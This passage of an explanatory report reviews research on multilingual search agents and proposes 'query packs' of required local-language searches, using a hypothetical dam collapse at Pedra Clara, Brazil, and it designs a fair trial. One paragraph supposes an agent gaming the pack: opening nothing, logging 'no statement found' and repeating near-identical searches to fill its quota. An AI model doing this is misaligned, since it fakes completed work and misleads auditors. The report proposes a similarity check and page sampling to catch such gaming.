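Most systems also relied heavily on English. For eight of the nine groups in the multilingual task, English articles made up 36–58% of the citations in the long reports, although the collection was divided evenly among four languages. Citations don't necessarily need to be split evenly, because the assessors only had to find important facts in two of the four languages, and all of them could read English.

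The ninth group's system set aside 2,500 characters of each long report for each language, according to *Team IDACCS at TREC 2025* by Conroy, Green and colleagues. These reports cited about seven articles in each language. For short reports, the system instead pooled the translated articles and kept the ten that ranked highest. Lawrie and colleagues report that the short reports cited only English articles. Neither paper explains why. The ranking model may have ranked English articles higher, or the system may have recorded citations incorrectly.

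Conroy and colleagues also compared two ways of retrieving the same number of articles. They took either the top *n* from each of four languages or the top 4*n* from a single search across all four. Taking the top *n* from each language found more of the needed facts, but the paper gives no figures for the difference. This comparison is the closest thing to a test of a query pack, because the two methods differed only in how they divided the articles among languages.

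It is less clear that the method improved the finished reports. In automatic grading, the team's best coverage was 60.4% on long reports, close to the competition's best of 64.4%, and 41.0% on short reports, further below the best of 50.0%. One would expect this pattern if reserving space for each language helped, but Conroy and colleagues credit their strong results on long reports to good control of length.

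A system can also divide its results by question, which is closer to the pack for Pedra Clara. NIST's *Proceedings* (2025) describe an entry by GenAIus Technologies that wrote questions for each request and gave each question an equal share of the search results. The entry came first on one of the main measures in the retrieval task, and one of its long reports had the highest coverage in the competition. These rankings compare whole systems, so they don't show how much the equal shares contributed.

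### Searching for drugs in English and Chinese

Investors and drug companies look for promising drugs that other companies are developing, and the first public sign of one may be a short article in a local trade publication. *Hunt Globally* (Vinogradov, Vinogradova et al., 2026) introduces Bioptic Agent, a search agent for this task, and a benchmark to test it.

The benchmark's builders used something very like a query pack. They chose two to five news outlets in each of ten regions, including five Portuguese-language outlets in Brazil. Software then ran searches for every combination of region, language, outlet and stage of drug development. The searches used general phrases such as "licensing agreement" instead of company names, so that well-known companies wouldn't dominate the results.

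This produced 1,255 possible drugs, of which 798 passed the first checks. The researchers removed drugs already well covered in American media and wrote queries that each had one of the remaining drugs among its correct answers. The final test had 22 queries. Nobody measured how many drugs the schedule missed, so this didn't test the schedule itself.

Bioptic Agent works in rounds. One copy of the agent searches in English and another in Chinese. A checker tests each drug they find against the query, and another component removes duplicates. A "coach" then suggests three narrower directions for the search. The agent scores each direction it has tried:

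reward = share of results that are valid × number of new valid drugs

If a direction returns 20 drugs, of which 10 are valid and four of those are new, its reward is 0.5 × 4 = 2. To choose the next direction, the agent compares

W/N + 1.2 × √(ln M / N)

Here W is the direction's total reward, N is how often the agent has tried it or a refinement of it, and M is the same count for the broader direction it came from. Suppose M is 5. A direction with an average reward of 2 after one try scores 3.52, while one with an average of 2.5 after three tries scores 3.38. The agent would choose the first direction because it has been explored less. An agent could use a similar rule to allocate the searches left after it completes a query pack.

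| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioptic Agent | 73.0% | 87.7% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | 63.6% | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 54.5% | 63.4% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.4% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 36.4% | 64.8% | 46.6% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 40.9% | 48.1% | 44.2% |
| Exa Websets | 18.2% | 51.5% | 26.9% |

Recall here is the share of the 22 queries for which a system found the known drug. Bioptic Agent found about 16 and Gemini 3.1 Deep Think found 14, a lead of only about two drugs. Bioptic Agent's lead in precision is much larger, but a language model judged precision. Experts checked a sample of the drugs the model had accepted and found that 88% were correct.

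The test may also favour Bioptic Agent because the researchers used the agent's own checker to help validate the queries. Several of the researchers work for Bioptic, the company that developed the agent. The rival models date from early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

The results don't show whether searching in Chinese helped. Vinogradov and colleagues tested a simpler version that lacked both the separate English and Chinese searches and the tree of search directions. It did about as well as the full version for the first five rounds, then stopped improving, although by the tenth round it had run 50 search agents, compared with 20 for the full version. Either change could explain why it stopped improving. The simpler version could also still search in Chinese. Separating the two effects would require a version that keeps the tree but searches only in English.

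### Deciding what to cover before searching

A query pack is written before any results arrive and sets out what a complete search must include. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this kind of planning to prepare Salesforce's sales staff for customer meetings. Before searching, the system outlines the questions it needs to answer, because early results might steer it towards whatever is easiest to find. Each agent then lists the information it must have before it can stop.

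The researchers tested the system on ten customer accounts. They used a checklist of 124 questions and scored each answer from 1 to 5.

| Version | Average coverage score | Public searches | Internal searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.31 | 327 | 90 |
| No stopping criteria for agents | 4.02 | 224 | 64 |
| No outline | 3.80 | 198 | 57 |
| Steps run one at a time | 4.10 | 368 | 112 |

Removing the stopping criteria lowered coverage, but it also cut the number of searches by 31%, so the criteria may have helped mainly by making the agents search for longer. The number of searches can't fully explain the scores, though, because the version that ran its steps one at a time used 15% more searches than the full system and still scored lower. That version also gave every step all the earlier results, which may have distracted the agents.

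The full system scored 4.31 with GPT-4.1 and 4.01 with the newer GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 did better on a public benchmark with no fixed report template. Choubey and colleagues suggest that the sales template left less for the model to plan, and that GPT-5.1 sometimes added unrequested material. A query pack might likewise help a weak agent more than a strong one. The study didn't compare languages, so it is evidence for planning in advance but not for searching in local languages.

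Wonnink tested a related approach, which chooses searches that differ from one another and then runs more to fill gaps in the findings. Each part improved the reports, and using both improved them more. These tests used general and academic questions, so they don't show whether the approach finds more local sources.

### Why translating an English list is not enough

The cheapest way to make a Portuguese pack would be to write it in English and machine-translate it. Qi and colleagues showed how this can fail in experiments with MARS, which searches documents for exact words. They compared three ways of getting names in other languages for MARS to search for.

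| Source of the names | Searches that found nothing | Searches that found the right entity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| External translation service | 39.0% | 54.9% | 38.3% |
| The model's own translation | 32.2% | 54.1% | 37.1% |
| Names found in the documents | 24.3% | 56.7% | 40.3% |

In one example of the third method, MARS found a Chinese page that also gave the English title *Beauty and the Beast*, then used that title in its next search. The external service led to the most empty searches but slightly more correct answers than the model's own translations, so counting empty searches is not enough to judge a method. Ordinary search engines tolerate some spelling differences, so the problem should be smaller on the web.

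The names of institutions are the main risk in the pack for Pedra Clara. For "prosecutor's office", Brazilian journalists usually write *Ministério Público* or, for the state prosecutors in Minas Gerais, MPMG, so a search for a literal translation such as *gabinete do promotor* could miss their reports. Whoever writes the pack should take its terms from Brazilian documents, and the agent should search again with any new names it finds.

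### Objections to query packs

The searches cost little for one event, but the cost adds up with routine monitoring. Six searches a day for each of 200 municipalities would come to 1,200 a day, before any follow-up. Conroy and colleagues estimate that a report cost about $0.01 with their fixed summarising process and about $0.50 with an agent, so 200 reports a day would cost about $2 with the fixed process or $100 with an agent. People's time would probably cost much more, because someone who knows each country has to write the packs, keep them current and check the search results.

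Searches in some languages may also return very little. In *Sources of Truth*, ChatGPT gave an average of 17.5 sources for questions in English but 4.3 for questions in Twi, a language of Ghana, and a third of its Twi answers had no sources. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in each of the seven languages tested. If an agent's search engine handles a language badly, switching to another one may help more than a longer list of required searches.

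Adding languages can make results worse. When Qi and colleagues gave an untrained agent document collections in more and more languages, its accuracy gradually fell. A pack should therefore include only the languages in which people at the scene are likely to publish. For Pedra Clara, that is Portuguese. Choosing the languages in advance would prevent a common error in CocoonBench, where agents often tried several languages but missed one they needed.

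Packs also go out of date as newspapers close and agencies change their names. The log would then show more empty results, which an analyst could mistake for a lack of news. One safeguard is to run the pack every month on a past event with well-known documents, such as the 2019 dam collapse at Brumadinho in Minas Gerais. If it no longer finds the civil defence bulletins about the collapse, something has changed in the pack, the search engine or the agency's website. This check wouldn't reveal a newspaper that started last year, so the agent also needs to choose some searches itself.

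An agent could also complete the list without doing useful work. It might run the union search, open nothing and record that it found no statement. It might also repeat nearly the same search to use up its quota. Qi and colleagues found that 22.3% of an agent's searches were repeats when its training didn't reward it for avoiding them, compared with 4.9% when it did. They measured the similarity of two searches by dividing the number of words they share by the number of different words in both:

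similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The search "Barragem Pedra Clara desaparecidos" has four words. Adding "hoje" ("today") makes a second search that shares four of its five words with the first, so their similarity is 0.8. An auditor could apply this measure to the log and ignore near-duplicates when checking whether the agent had completed the pack. The auditor should also open a sample of the pages behind the entries marked "nothing relevant".

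A more serious objection is that a quota for local sources could let propaganda into reports. Conroy and colleagues' long reports cited about seven Russian articles each, while the other groups in the multilingual task averaged between 0.7 and 2.3. RAGTIME's assessors checked whether an article supported the sentence citing it, but they didn't have to check whether the article was true. A false claim copied accurately from a state newspaper could therefore count as well supported.

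For this reason, a pack should require the agent to search for a type of source but should never require the agent to cite it. The log should also show who owns each outlet. In Pedra Clara, the local newspaper might depend on advertising from the mining company, and the union has its own dispute with the company. Searching for both, as well as the prosecutors and civil defence, makes one side's account less likely to go unchallenged. In a country where the state controls every outlet, an agent with a good pack may still find only the government's version, and its answer should say so.

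### How to test a query pack fairly

A fair trial would give one agent the same questions with no pack, with an English pack, and with a pack in the local language. The two packs would list the same types of source and leave place names unchanged. Comparing the English pack with no pack would show the value of having a list, and comparing the two packs would show the value of the local language.

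All three versions need the same budget, for instance 30 searches and 40 opened pages, with the required searches counted towards it. Otherwise, the pack could do better just because the agent searched more. The trial should also hold constant reasoning effort and whether the agent adds its reasoning to each query, the two settings that Lu and colleagues varied.

Before any agent runs, someone who reads the local language would list the relevant local documents for each event, using phone calls and visits to official websites as well as search engines. A different person must write the packs without seeing that list, because otherwise the packs could contain the answers. It would be best to write one pack for each country and type of event, then fill in the place names automatically, to test whether a pack works for an event its author didn't have in mind.

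The main measure would be recall of the listed documents. For every document the agent missed, the researchers would search for its exact title. If the search engine still couldn't find it, the document would probably be missing from the index. Suppose the list has ten documents, four of them are missing from the index, and the agent finds three. Its recall is 30% overall but 50% among the documents it could have found. A pack can substantially improve only the second figure.

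The researchers should also record which documents the agent opened and cited, and whether its answer used their facts. An agent that finds a local notice may still rely on an English article that contradicts it. Retraining has reduced this problem only in small models. If the agent finds relevant local documents that are not on the list, someone who doesn't know which version found them should judge whether to add them. The revised list would then apply to all three versions.

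Sixty events from several countries would be enough to detect a large effect. If the difference in recall between two versions had a standard deviation of about 30 points across events, the average difference would have a margin of error of about 8 points (1.96 × 30/√60). The researchers should run each event through all three versions on the same day, in random order, and repeat each run a few times.

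These invented results show how to interpret the trial:

| No pack | English pack | Local-language pack | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 45% | Searching in the local language made most of the difference |
| 20% | 43% | 45% | Listing the types of source made most of the difference |
| 20% | 21% | 22% | The pack barely helped, so the problem is probably in the index or the ranking |

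An easier first step would be to tell agents, in half of the runs, which languages each CocoonBench task requires, and compare their accuracy with that in the other half. This would not need lists of local documents.

If the full trial went ahead, it would be worth including a fourth version that replaces the pack with a single instruction to search in the local language. If that version did as well as the local-language pack, nobody would need to write and maintain the lists.
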